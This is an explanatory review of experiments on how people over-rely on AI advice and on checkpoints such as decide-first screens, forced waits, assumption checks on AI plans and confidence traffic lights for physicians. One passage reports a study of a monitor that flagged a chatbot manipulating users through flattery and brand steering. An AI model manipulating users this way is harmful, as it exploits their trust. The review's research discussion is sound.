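People who see an AI's answer first tend to reason from it. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tried to prevent this by building cognitive forcing functions, borrowed from medicine, into a screen that gives AI advice. Their 2021 experiment, reported in *To Trust or to Think*, used a simulated AI and is old for this field. But later researchers still treat it as a starting point, and it reports enough detail to apply the break-even condition.

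### Replacing the rice

The 199 participants were crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. They looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and replaced it with a low-carbohydrate ingredient of similar flavour. They made each choice from a list of about ten. Someone guessing would get the first choice right about 10% of the time and both right about 1%.

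The simulated AI correctly identified the main source of carbohydrates in 75% of the meals. In the others, it overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing one that was already low in carbohydrates. Participants could catch these errors without expert knowledge. For example, if there was rice on the plate but not in the AI's list of ingredients, the suggestion was probably wrong.

Buçinca and colleagues tested three forcing functions. In the first, participants made a decision, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer. In the second, they had to wait 30 seconds, supposedly while the AI processed the image. In the third, they saw the suggestion only after clicking a button to ask for it. The researchers hoped that deciding first would make people wonder why the AI disagreed, that waiting would lead them to form their own guess, and that asking for advice would lead them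 to read the explanation that came with it.

For comparison, two ordinary versions showed the suggestion and its explanation immediately, and one also stated how confident the AI was whenever it was unsure. Another version had no AI. Each participant answered 12 scored questions with each of two versions, and the AI was wrong on three of the 12.

The table shows how often participants found the main source of carbohydrates. The last row is an approximate calculation from the published averages.

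| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Made another mistake when the AI was wrong | – | 27% | 26% |
| Correct when the AI was right (derived) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

Forcing cut over-reliance by 16 percentage points, and participants gave about as many other wrong answers as before. Most of those who stopped following the AI must therefore have found the right ingredient, not just rejected its advice. But people with no AI still did much better on the same meals. Wrong advice lowered the share of correct answers by 41 points on the ordinary screens, and forcing recovered 19 of those points.

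The three forcing functions did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment cannot show whether deciding first works better than waiting. They may also have worked in different ways. Participants who never clicked to ask for the advice avoided being misled by it without getting any better at judging the AI's output.

### Did forcing break even?

Overall accuracy was almost the same with and without forcing, at 57% and 56%. The 19-point gain on wrong advice must therefore have come with a loss on right advice. If *c* is the rate of correct answers when the AI was right, the published averages imply:

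- Advice shown at once: 0.56 = 0.75*c* + 0.25 × 0.08, so *c* is about 0.72.
- Forcing functions: 0.57 = 0.75*c* + 0.25 × 0.27, so *c* is about 0.67.

Forcing gained 19 points on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong and lost about 5 on the rest. Averaged over all meals, that is a gain of 4.75 points and a loss of about 3.75. The 19-point gain was about 3.8 times the 5-point loss, just above the factor of 3 needed to break even when the AI is right on three quarters of meals.

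A net benefit of one point is too small to distinguish from zero. Each overall average has a standard error of about two points, so forcing could just as well have caused a small loss. The published averages are also rounded, and a statistical model adjusted them to account for each participant using two versions.

On the full task, which also required choosing the best replacement, the gain from forcing probably did not make up for the loss. Correct answers rose from 3% to 9% when the AI was wrong, but overall accuracy went from 35% to 33%, which was not a significant difference. The same calculation puts accuracy when the AI was right at about 46% without forcing and 41% with it. The gain was therefore only slightly larger than the loss, but it needed to be three times as large to break even.

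Participants also under-relied on the AI more often than they over-relied on it. When advice was shown immediately, they failed to use correct advice in about 21% of all decisions and followed wrong advice in about 16%. With forcing, those shares became 25% and 12%. If they had accepted every suggestion, they would have found the main source in 75% of meals.

If the AI were more accurate, say right 95% of the time, the same 19-point gain when its advice is wrong and 5-point loss when it is right would lower overall accuracy by nearly four points. Forcing would then be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong recommendation did more than five times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

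### Who benefits, and who minds

Participants rated the forcing functions as more complex than the ordinary screens (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), but did not find the task any harder (2.84 against 2.86). They said they would like to use the forcing functions almost as often as the ordinary screens (3.62 against 3.78), and more often than no AI (3.13).

Participants disliked the interventions, Buçinca says in *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* (Communications of the ACM). The average ratings suggest a milder reaction, since the differences in preference and trust between the forcing designs and the ordinary screens could be due to chance. Still, when the AI was wrong, participants did best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

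In the same article, the psychologist Giuseppe Riva predicts that professionals may put up with friction when the stakes are high, but that people making routine decisions will usually abandon a system that demands effort. The experiment could not test this because participants had no other tool to switch to, whereas an employee whose official AI tool makes them wait 30 seconds can open another chatbot.

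Buçinca and colleagues also measured need for cognition, a stable personality trait that describes how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. People who score high tend to look for more information and process it more deeply. The researchers split the participants at the median score and compared the effect of forcing between the two halves.

When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of people who correctly identified the main source of carbohydrates from 8% to 29% in the high-scoring half and from 9% to 26% in the low-scoring half. On the full task, the high scorers improved from 2% to 11%, while the low scorers' improvement from 3% to 6% was not significant. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing mostly benefits people who already enjoy thinking and could widen the gap between them and others.

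That conclusion is tentative because the researchers tested each half separately, and a significant gain in only one half does not establish that the two gains differ. Overall accuracy did not change significantly in either half. High scorers also followed wrong advice more often than low scorers on the ordinary screens (77% against 50%), mainly because low scorers made more mistakes of their own. Later work is consistent with the conclusion, though. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* cites research in which high scorers also gained more from AI explanations without a recommendation.

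High scorers gained the most from the forcing functions but trusted them less than the ordinary screens and were less keen to use them. Low scorers rated both about the same. High scorers may have felt that they were already thinking and did not need to be forced to, although their results with the ordinary screens suggest otherwise.

### Adding friction to chatbot advice

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested other kinds of friction with advice from GPT-4o, a large language model that was then state of the art. The 400 participants answered two difficult logic questions from a law-school entrance test and estimated how many beans or sweets were in two jars. Everyone answered alone before seeing the AI's advice, so the experiment shows what these other kinds of friction add to a decide-first checkpoint.

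One group saw plain advice. A second saw the same advice with a reminder to verify it. A third saw advice with highlights on words that the model had been less certain of when it wrote them. The fourth saw an argument that implied an answer without stating it. The table gives the results for the logic questions, counting only cases in which the participant and the AI had disagreed.

| Version of the advice | Accepted right advice | Rejected wrong advice |
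|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 56% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| Answer only implied | 58% | 63% |

Highlighting and implied answers made participants reject more wrong advice, but they seem to have rejected more right advice too. If the figures are taken at face value, highlighting would avoid lowering accuracy only if the AI were right in at most about 56% of disagreements, and implied answers only if it were right in at most about 70%. These limits are too high, because people who reject a wrong answer may keep a wrong answer of their own, and only 36% of participants' first answers were right. None of the versions significantly changed how many questions participants finally got right.

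Only the reminder seems to have helped with both kinds of advice, and it was also the least demanding version. But Bo and colleagues compared three versions with plain advice on their combined measure of appropriate reliance, once for the logic questions and three times for the jars, using different definitions of reliance. Of those 12 comparisons, only the reminder's on the logic questions showed a significant improvement (*p* = 0.04), and one such result could easily be due to chance. They also warn that people may learn to ignore a fixed reminder.

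For the jars, the implied version left out the last step of the AI's calculation, so participants had to work out its estimate themselves, and many didn't. The share who moved at all towards helpful advice fell from 91% to 67%, while the share who ignored unhelpful advice rose from 15% to 43%. Relative to the time they took on their first answer, participants who saw the implied version also spent nearly twice as long on the advice as those who saw the plain version.

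Participants' confidence was a poor guide to when they needed help. On the logic questions, it rose more after they wrongly accepted or rejected advice than after they chose correctly. If employees can skip a checkpoint whenever they feel sure, they may skip it when they are wrong.

*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) later tested deciding first on its own. It randomly assigned 240 trainee teachers to decide before seeing AI recommendations, to see the recommendations first, or to work without AI. Those who decided first were less susceptible to misleading recommendations. Half of the AI's 12 recommendations were misleading, so deciding first would improve overall accuracy if it helped more on wrong advice than it hurt on right advice. That is much easier to achieve than it would be with a more accurate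 AI, which would give wrong advice less often.

Requiring people to write something has had less success. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a 150-person experiment with a tool that monitored conversations with a chatbot for manipulation, such as flattery or steering people towards a brand. Without the tool's help, participants followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations. A warning at the moment of manipulation reduced this to 53.7%. When participants also had to write a response to the warning, the figure was 63.0%, which did not differ significantly from either of the others.

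That result casts doubt on the assumption that more effort means better protection, though with about 30 people in each group, it does not show that writing made the warning less effective. The researchers suggest that composing a reply may have distracted people from the chatbot's message, but they did not measure attention. *AI Watchdog* also cites an experiment by Vejandla and colleagues in which cognitive forcing failed to reduce a biased AI's influence on decisions about mental health emergencies. Ranganathan and Ye's decision pause relies on a similar assumption about effort.

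### Is over-reliance a reasonable way to save effort?

If forcing works by making people think, giving them only part of an explanation should help, because they have to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (de Jong, Paananen and colleagues, 2025) tested this in two experiments. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. The AI's suggestion came with no explanation, a partial one or a full one.

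Partial explanations, which withhold information to provoke thought, reduced over-reliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. De Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, adds that participants engaged with the partial explanations when they felt able to solve the problem themselves and otherwise relied on the AI.

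This pattern fits the cost-benefit account that Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues propose in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. A person can solve the problem alone, check the AI's answer, or accept it without checking. Accepting takes almost no effort, so people will do it unless checking is easy enough or a right answer is valuable enough.

A simplified calculation shows what this means for a busy employee. Let *e* be the chance that the AI is wrong, *d* the chance that a check would reveal the error, *H* the cost of missing it and *t* the cost of the check. Checking is worthwhile if

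*e* × *d* × *H* > *t*

Suppose the AI is wrong 5% of the time, a check catches half of its errors, and each check takes four minutes. Checking saves time overall only if a missed error wastes more than 160 minutes. If a colleague or customer would lose most of that time, the employee has little personal reason to check. Workload creep makes skipping the check more tempting, because four minutes are worth more to someone with a backlog.

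Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with a total of 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right about 80% of the time, close to people's accuracy when working alone. The researchers varied how hard it was to check the suggestion and what participants gained by being right.

Without explanations, people over-relied on the AI more in medium mazes than in easy ones. Highlighting the AI's route on the maze measurably reduced over-reliance only in hard mazes, which took the most work to trace unaided. When the AI was wrong, its highlighted route crossed a wall, so people could check it by following the line. A written list of the same steps, such as "left, up, right", was harder to follow and did not help. In an exploratory test, the route turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people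 who saw this version followed wrong advice.

In a study of 114 people, participants also over-relied less when each correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. In another study, people doing a maze task gave up more of their possible earnings to get an explanation when the maze was harder or the explanation was easier to read. These results suggest that people have some control over whether they over-rely.

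On this account, forcing functions work by reducing the time and effort people save by relying on the AI. Someone who has already chosen an ingredient has done most of the work needed to check the suggestion, and someone who must wait 30 seconds can't save that time by accepting immediately. Buçinca's findings on need for cognition also fit, since thinking is less of a burden to people who enjoy it. But those findings fit dual-process theory too, as does the effect of a bonus, because money could prompt people to switch to slow thinking. Neither set of experiments rules out the other explanation.

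If people are trying to save effort, some will type any first answer just to see the AI's. In that case, a company would do better to make checking quicker, reduce the number of outputs each person must judge, or reward people for catching errors than to add another interruption.

Checking is easier to speed up for mazes than for most work. The researchers wrote the explanations and made sure that every wrong answer had a visible flaw. A language model can give a fluent argument for a wrong answer, and an error in a sales forecast isn't as visible as a line crossing a wall. Software tests are more like the blue route in the maze, because a failed test shows an engineer that something is wrong without their having to read every line of code.

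### Skill after the AI is gone

All of these experiments measured immediate decisions. A checkpoint could help people stay able to judge AI output a year later even if it doesn't improve their accuracy now, or fail to do so despite good results in the first session. De Jong points out that most studies of AI-assisted decisions last only one session, so they can't show whether people are keeping or losing their own expertise.

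To measure this, researchers need to take the AI away. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) defines a "skilling effect", which compares two kinds of unaided decision:

skilling effect = quality after repeated AI help − quality with no AI help at any point

A negative skilling effect means that people lost skill, or gained less than they would have with ordinary practice. Measuring it requires a comparison with people who never had AI, because anyone who does a task for months may improve at it. If a group's accuracy rises from 60% to 65% while it uses AI, and similar people without AI reach 72%, the skilling effect is minus 7 points, even though the group improved.

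Short experiments give some reason to worry that AI help weakens people's skills. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles and could ask a simulated AI for help, at a cost that the researchers varied. They asked more often when help cost less, as the cost-benefit account predicts. Those who had asked for help did worse once it was no longer available. But people who struggle with puzzles are likely to ask for more help, so the help may not have caused the difference. If it did, a screen that makes people ask for advice might preserve some skill just by making help less convenient.

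How people use the AI also seems to matter. De Jong cites a study by Riedl and Bogert of chess players who received AI feedback, which found that how players engaged with the feedback determined whether they improved or stagnated. There is less evidence from professional work. *Brainrot* (2026) describes research on endoscopists, doctors who examine the inside of the body with a camera, that compared the quality of their colonoscopies before and after they were exposed to AI. The researchers linked their findings to over-reliance, which they thought made clinicians less motivated, focused and responsible. The study looked at AI assistance in general and did not test a checkpoint.

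*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) comes closer to testing a remedy. It gave people feedback meant to make them think about how they were using a language model, and they handed less of their thinking over to the model. That may help preserve learning, but reducing reliance again proved easier than improving what people could do. The researchers describe it as a further challenge to make people perform better afterwards, without help, than those who never had AI.

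De Jong also suggests that prompts to reflect could themselves weaken skill. A professional who questions AI output only when prompted may never learn to do it unprompted, and would lose both the AI and the reminder to think if the company changed tools. A fair trial would therefore compare people who had used AI with a checkpoint, people who had used it without one, and people who had worked alone. All three groups would then judge new cases without AI or prompts, and afterwards review new AI output, still without prompts.

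## Checking an AI plan's assumptions before accepting the draft

Most experiments on forcing functions use questions with a single right answer, such as which ingredient to replace. At work, people often review something longer, such as a report that an AI tool writes after listing the steps it will take. One bad step in that plan can spoil a draft that reads well. In July and August 2025, researchers tested whether questions about the plan help people notice bad steps. Their experiment is a close test of the decision pause, although it asks people to examine the plan's assumptions rather than argue against it.

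### What participants saw and did

The researchers recruited 214 people online, mostly in the UK, for a session of about an hour. Participants took on five office roles, such as a researcher who reports to an app's design team on what users think. In each task they read the instructions and source material, then saw an AI plan of four to six steps followed by a finished draft. GPT-4o had written the plans and drafts in advance, so everyone judged the same ones. Three of the plans contained a planted error, which carried over into the draft.

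| Task | Error in the plan |
|---|---|
| Library notice (a short warm-up) | None |
| Report on app reviews | One step emphasises praise, although many reviews are complaints |
| Persuasive essay on importing medicines | None |
| Summary of council minutes | No step covers follow-up actions, which the task asked for |
| News summary for the Anne Frank House | Two needless steps distract from the new research finding |

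Participants rated how close the draft was to being ready, went through their checkpoint and rated it again. They then wrote feedback on what needed fixing, or "No feedback" if nothing did. Good feedback could earn a bonus. The checkpoint depended on the group:

- The 60 people in the control group clicked "Proceed".
- The 45 people with the assumption check picked a step of the plan and said what it took for granted, either by ticking suggested answers or by writing their own. They had to do this for at least one step, and on average they did it for several.
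- The 50 people with the what-if prompt chose the most critical step and wrote a few words about what would happen if it failed or changed.
- The remaining 59 people did the assumption check and then the what-if prompt.

The two prompts asked for different kinds of thinking, but they also differed in how much they revealed about the errors. The what-if questions followed a fixed template, while GPT-4o wrote the suggested assumptions separately for each step, and some of them nearly revealed the error. For the step that emphasised praise, one option was that a balanced view of positives and negatives is more persuasive. For the council minutes, one option was that an executive doesn't need to know about action items, which the summary had left out. Anyone who opened those steps got a hint that the what-if prompt didn't give. An AI tool could generate similar hints in the workplace, but the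 experiment doesn't show how often they would point to a real fault.

### Turning feedback into a measure of reliance

The researchers read each piece of feedback and compared it with the planted errors. On the three faulty tasks, people counted as over-reliant if they accepted the plan or draft despite the error. On the two sound tasks, they counted as under-reliant if they rejected it. Across all five tasks, feedback counted as accurate if it identified the planted error, or found no problem where the researchers had planted none.

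This is closer to real reviewing than a choice between two buttons, but it makes under-reliance hard to measure. One of the two sound tasks was the warm-up, whose draft was only 45 words, so the measure depends heavily on the essay. The essay is also visibly flawed, because it cites "the drug_importation_facts.md file" as the source of a statistic even though it is meant for a meeting with a health ministry. A careful reader who asked for that citation to be removed could have been counted as under-reliant. Over-reliance is uncertain too, because someone who wrote "No feedback" to finish sooner looks the same as someone who believed the draft was good.

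### What the checkpoints changed

The table shows how the groups ranked on each measure and which differences were statistically significant. The researchers corrected the *p*-values for the number of comparisons, except for workload, where a single test covered all four groups.

| Measure | Order of the groups | Significant differences |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | Lowest with the assumption check, highest with what-if | Assumption check vs what-if (*p* = 0.008) |
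| Under-reliance | Lowest with the assumption check, highest in the control group | None |
| Accuracy | Assumption check, both, control, what-if | Assumption check vs what-if (*p* = 0.04) |
| Changed their readiness rating | Assumption check, both, what-if, control | Assumption check vs control and vs what-if (both *p* = 0.03) |
| Workload | Similar | None (*p* = 0.39) |
| Helpfulness of the prompt | Both prompts together rated highest | Both vs assumption check (*p* = 0.0001) and vs what-if (*p* = 0.01) |

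For over-reliance, the difference between the assumption check and the what-if prompt had a Cramér's V of 0.19, which measures the strength of an association from 0 to 1. That corresponds to a gap of about 15 to 19 percentage points if the overall rate of over-reliance was between 20% and 80%.

No checkpoint differed significantly from the control on over-reliance. People with the what-if prompt missed planted errors more often than people who only clicked "Proceed", so part of the gap between the assumption and what-if prompts comes from the what-if group doing badly. The assumption check may still have helped. With 45 people in one group and 60 in the other, the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit of ten points.

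Even the significant result is less certain than its *p*-value suggests. The published statistics match a test that treats all 285 responses from the two groups as independent, but each person gave three, and someone who skims one draft will probably skim the next. If the correlation between one person's responses was above about 0.24, the corrected *p*-value would exceed the usual threshold of 0.05.

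### A statistical model with the opposite result

The researchers also fitted a mixed-effects model that accounts for repeated responses from the same person and adjusts for the task, people's experience with AI and how they like to think. Its accuracy estimates rank the four groups in exactly the reverse order.

| Group | Rank on raw accuracy | Accuracy estimated by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption check | 1st | 33% |
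| Both prompts | 2nd | 42% |
| Control | 3rd | 52% |
| What-if prompt | 4th | 58% |

In the model, the odds of giving accurate feedback were 0.45 times as high with the assumption check as in the control group (95% CI 0.27 to 0.75). The researchers nevertheless describe the model as consistent with the raw results.

The outcome coding could explain the conflict. If the model coded inaccurate feedback as 1 and accurate feedback as 0, then 33% would be the assumption group's rate of mistakes, and the order would match the raw results. The technical appendix gives some support for this. People were less accurate on the faulty tasks than on the sound ones in the raw data, but more accurate on them in the model. Everyone did all five tasks, so adjusting for differences between people should not reverse that pattern. The appendix also describes the low estimate for the assumption check as a lower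 likelihood of judging the drafts *incorrectly*, which makes sense only if the model's outcome was mistakes.

But the appendix does not state that the coding was reversed. It defines 1 as a correct response and describes the assumption group as having the lowest adjusted accuracy. Its formula is narrower than the surrounding text, because it gives a 1 only for correctly identifying an error. Under that formula, nobody could score on the two sound tasks. That would explain why the faulty tasks scored higher, but not why the assumption group came last, since that group missed the fewest planted errors.

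Reversed coding also does not explain why the appendix reports two *p*-values for the difference between the assumption check and the control, 0.002 in one place and 0.33 in another. A correction for multiple comparisons would account for only a small part of that gap.

If the coding was reversed, the assumption check cut inaccurate feedback from 52% to 33%, which would be stronger evidence for the check than any of the raw comparisons. If the coding was as defined, the check cut *accurate* feedback by the same amount and did serious harm. The raw results are probably the better guide, because they are simple counts and the assumption check performs best on accuracy, over-reliance and under-reliance.

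The researchers claim that the assumption check was the most effective at reducing over-reliance and did not increase cognitive load. The raw results support a narrower claim, that people missed fewer planted errors with the assumption check than with the what-if prompt. The comparison with no checkpoint, which is needed to show that the check reduced over-reliance, was inconclusive. Participants rated their own workload, and those ratings do not show how many minutes the check took. Ticking suggested answers is also less work than thinking of an assumption unaided, as a reviewer without the software would have to do.

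### How people experienced the prompts

The researchers interviewed 12 other people, who thought aloud while working in three rounds, one with no prompt, one with the assumption check and one with the what-if prompt. They did the same two tasks in every round, so they already knew the drafts by the second. The interviews are therefore more useful for showing how people used the prompts than for comparing results.

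Before any prompt appeared, five of the 12 participants concentrated on the draft and paid less attention to the plan. Both prompts made people look at individual steps, and they often went back to source material they had barely read. One participant had skimmed the report on app reviews and did not know how to begin checking it. When the assumption check appeared, this person returned to one step and realised the AI had assumed it had information that the source didn't contain. A company might get some of this benefit just by requiring reviewers to open the source.

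Some participants said the what-if prompt made them think more deeply, but others found it tiring or disruptive. Many used it to double-check the plan's logic rather than work through the consequences of a failure. The prompt was also poorly suited to catching the planted errors. Asking for the most critical step drew attention away from needless steps, and limiting the choice to listed steps gave participants little reason to look for a missing one.

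Six interviewees liked the assumption check best, four preferred the what-if prompt and one preferred no prompt. Three found the assumption check least useful, typically because the AI's reasoning already seemed clear to them.

### When helpful and effective come apart

Participants who did both prompts gave them higher helpfulness ratings than participants who did only one. But the combination did not significantly reduce over-reliance compared with any other group. In the raw results, participants who did both were less accurate than those who did only the assumption check, and they found the process more mentally demanding. The researchers suggest that a second prompt may split people's attention. Either way, the experiment gives companies no reason to add a second checkpoint when one is enough.

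Participants rated the combination highest, their ratings of the two single prompts did not differ significantly, and more interviewees preferred the assumption check. These results do not support the researchers' claim that participants found the what-if prompt the most helpful. The evidence that people overrate a checkpoint is therefore stronger for the combination than for the what-if prompt.

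People can also underrate a checkpoint that works. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) tested a checkpoint placed before the AI wrote anything. In the study, 297 US workers wrote two policy and business briefs with GPT-5.3. For the first brief, about half the participants used panels that asked who the reader was, what the brief should achieve, and which approach, structure and considerations the AI should use. The others used an ordinary chat window and could plan as much or as little as they liked.

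The panels led to better briefs. Another AI model scored the text without its formatting and rated these briefs 0.09 points higher on a four-point scale, a small but statistically significant difference. Human raters scored 107 of the 594 briefs and found a gap of 0.44 points, but they saw the original formatting, and people who used the panels tended to produce more headings, which may have impressed the raters. However, participants with the panels rated the AI 0.34 points less helpful on a five-point scale, felt less in control, and reported a higher workload (4.71 out of 10, against 3.96).

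The panels also made the first brief slower to write, at an average of 27.8 minutes with them and 16.4 without. For someone who writes ten briefs a week, that would add almost two hours. But when everyone wrote the second brief without panels, the people who had used them earlier still wrote slightly better briefs, gave the AI clearer instructions, and took no longer than the others. If that lasts beyond a single session, people might need the panels only occasionally. Kewenig and colleagues did not plant any errors, so their experiment shows that planning improves a draft but doesn't show whether it helps people catch mistakes in one.

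Confidence can be as misleading as ratings of helpfulness. *Can You Tell Me?* (2026), an experiment on online search, found that people who saw a biased AI summary were less likely to answer correctly than a baseline group. People who saw the same summary with an AI assistant that guided them in evaluating information were about as accurate as the baseline group, but less confident than the other participants. A manager who surveyed their confidence might conclude that the assistant had made things worse.

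Greater awareness does not prove better judgement either. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, built a writing screen that shows people how closely their text matches the AI's suggestions. The four people who tried it seemed more aware of what they had borrowed, but the trial did not test whether they would notice a bad suggestion.

### Giving a reason for every decision

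The clearest evidence that a written checkpoint can make people more selective comes from a university data science course. In *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026), students wrote a short research proposal, then received eight AI suggestions for improving it. Four suggestions were sound, and four had deliberate flaws: an invented or misapplied theory with fake references, an irrelevant data source, a faulty interpretation of possible results, and an unsuitable structure. The researchers randomly assigned 65 of the students to accept or reject each suggestion, and another 64 to also write a brief reason for each decision.

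| | Decision only | Decision and reason |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted flawed suggestions | 65% | 41% |
| Accepted sound suggestions | 81% | 86% |
| Accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |

The drop in acceptance of flawed suggestions was statistically significant, and acceptance of sound ones did not fall, so the students who wrote reasons became better at telling the two apart. Deciding on each suggestion separately did not seem to help by itself. In a third group, which could accept everything with one click, 32% did so, almost the same as the 31% who accepted all eight suggestions one at a time.

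This result is more favourable to writing than the one in *AI Watchdog*, where writing a response to a warning brought no clear benefit. The tasks differed, and explaining one's own decision may direct attention to the suggestion itself. But Tao and colleagues cannot separate the effect of giving reasons from the effect of taking longer. Being asked for a reason may also have led participants to suspect that some of the suggestions were bad.

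Many of the reasons were shallow. Students accepted flawed suggestions with comments such as "worth adding", and some rejected every flawed suggestion with the same comment, "Not really necessary". Students most often rejected the invented theory because it contradicted their argument or was irrelevant to it. Eighteen gave only that reason, while 14 questioned whether the theory was true. The results count all of them as successes, but many of the 18 might have accepted a fake source that supported their argument. A company that wants people to verify facts would do better to ask them where they checked a claim than why they agree with it.

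Flawed suggestions were also far more common than they would be with a good AI tool, which made it easier for the requirement's gains to offset its losses. If 95% of the suggestions were right, a 24-point gain on flawed suggestions would offset a loss of only about 1.3 points on sound ones. The classroom results are compatible with a loss of around four points, so they aren't enough to conclude that the requirement would help overall with such a tool.

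It would also take more time per error caught. Among students who did not accept everything, those who wrote reasons typically took about 22 seconds longer per suggestion. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the same improvement would stop one extra flawed suggestion for about every 83 reviewed, and reviewing those 83 would take half an hour longer.

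## Warnings and pauses aimed at the risky cases

A checkpoint on every AI recommendation mostly interrupts people when the advice is right. One that appeared only in risky cases would take less time and give people fewer chances to reject good advice. In one trial, doctors made better diagnoses when each AI recommendation came with a traffic-light rating. In another experiment, a pause helped when it appeared only to people who said they trusted the AI a great deal. But neither study compared its warning or pause with one shown every time, and both relied on a signal that would be less dependable in the workplace.

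### Planted errors and trained doctors

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences and colleagues began by measuring how strongly incorrect AI advice misleads doctors trained to use AI. Their 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training on what large language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

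Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o for each one. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, received error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
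| Accuracy of top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These averages include the cases where both groups saw sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the planted errors lowered the reasoning score by about 28 points in the cases they affected. The physicians could also ignore ChatGPT, and only about 70% consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the drop was probably larger among those who read the flawed advice. The physicians had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, so over-reliance occurred without a severe shortage of time.

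Twenty hours of training did not protect these physicians from wrong advice. The trial cannot show whether the training helped, because it had no untrained group. An earlier trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, has the same limitation, since all its participants had training too.

In that earlier trial, physicians who could use a language model scored 71.4%, against 42.6% for those with only conventional resources. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who could consult it. A warning that made physicians disregard sound recommendations could therefore make them lose much of the benefit.

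### A traffic light for each recommendation

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, then tested a remedy with 72 physicians with AI training. The physicians again diagnosed six cases with optional AI advice. This time the advice came from ChatGPT-5.1, and every physician's advice contained planted errors in three cases.

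The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on medical benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and a rating of each recommendation, shown as a number and a colour. According to the trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the rating was the average confidence of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, the model that had supplied the advice.

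| Colour | Average confidence of the three models |
|---|---|
| Red | Below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy |
| Orange | At or above its benchmark accuracy, but below 100% |
| Green | 100% |

The average could reach 100% only if all three models were completely confident, so green lights may have been rare. If so, most recommendations carried some kind of warning, and the scheme was less selective than its colours suggest.

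Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the control group (95% CI 1.4 to 13.9). That gain is about half the size of the 14-point loss in the first trial, but the comparison is rough because the physicians and the AI model were different, and the confidence interval runs from almost none of that loss to nearly all of it.

The score also does not directly measure how often physicians accepted wrong advice. The scoring rules, which Syfrah (2026) reproduces from the trial registry, give 18 points for the most accurate top diagnosis and 9 for a reasonable one. Physicians could earn more points for listing other plausible diagnoses, findings for and against each, and sensible next steps. A physician who rejected a flawed recommendation but chose another wrong diagnosis could still miss most of the points.

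### Did the lights make doctors more selective?

The 7.6-point result combines sound and flawed recommendations, so it does not show whether the cues made physicians reject good advice. The registration includes a plan to compare the effect across confidence signals.

The average does limit the possibilities. Let *g* be the gain in score on flawed recommendations and *l* the loss on sound ones. Because half of the recommendations were flawed,

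(*g* − *l*) / 2 = 7.6

so *g* was 15.2 points larger than *l*. The cues could have added 15.2 points on flawed advice and cost nothing on sound advice, or added 25.2 and cost 10. They could also have helped with both.

With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the cues would meet the break-even condition only if they lowered performance by less than about 0.8 points when the advice was sound.

### Information or attention?

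Most of the checkpoints tested on doctors and office workers prompted people to think again without indicating whether the AI was wrong. Even guided reflection, which helped doctors with some difficult cases, has them review facts they already have. The traffic light added new evidence by showing three language models' assessments of the recommendation. A physician could therefore have improved by ignoring every recommendation with a red light, without thinking any harder.

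The benchmark figure was a third possible influence. It was the same in every case, so it could not help physicians decide which recommendation to doubt, but it could have made them more or less sceptical of all six. The trial tested the figure and the lights together, so it cannot separate their effects.

Researchers could test how much of the benefit came from attention by showing another group the same number of red lights on randomly chosen cases. If this group did as well as physicians with real ratings, the information in the colour would matter little, and a company could use a plain reminder instead of paying for three model ratings. If the group did no better than the controls, the benefit would come mainly from the information, and the trial would be poor support for a pause that gives no information.

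### Pausing people who trust the AI most

Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, targeted people's attitudes instead of the AI's likely errors. For each of 30 questions, participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence, made a final choice and learned which answer was right. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

People with at least an undergraduate degree answered school science questions with two options, and were right 67% of the time without help. Doctors chose among four possible diagnoses, and were right 74% of the time without help. In most of the experiments, the researchers used a simulated AI that was right on 71% of questions, or 64% in a version that overstated its confidence. They assigned 30 people to each condition for the science questions and 20 to each for the diagnoses.

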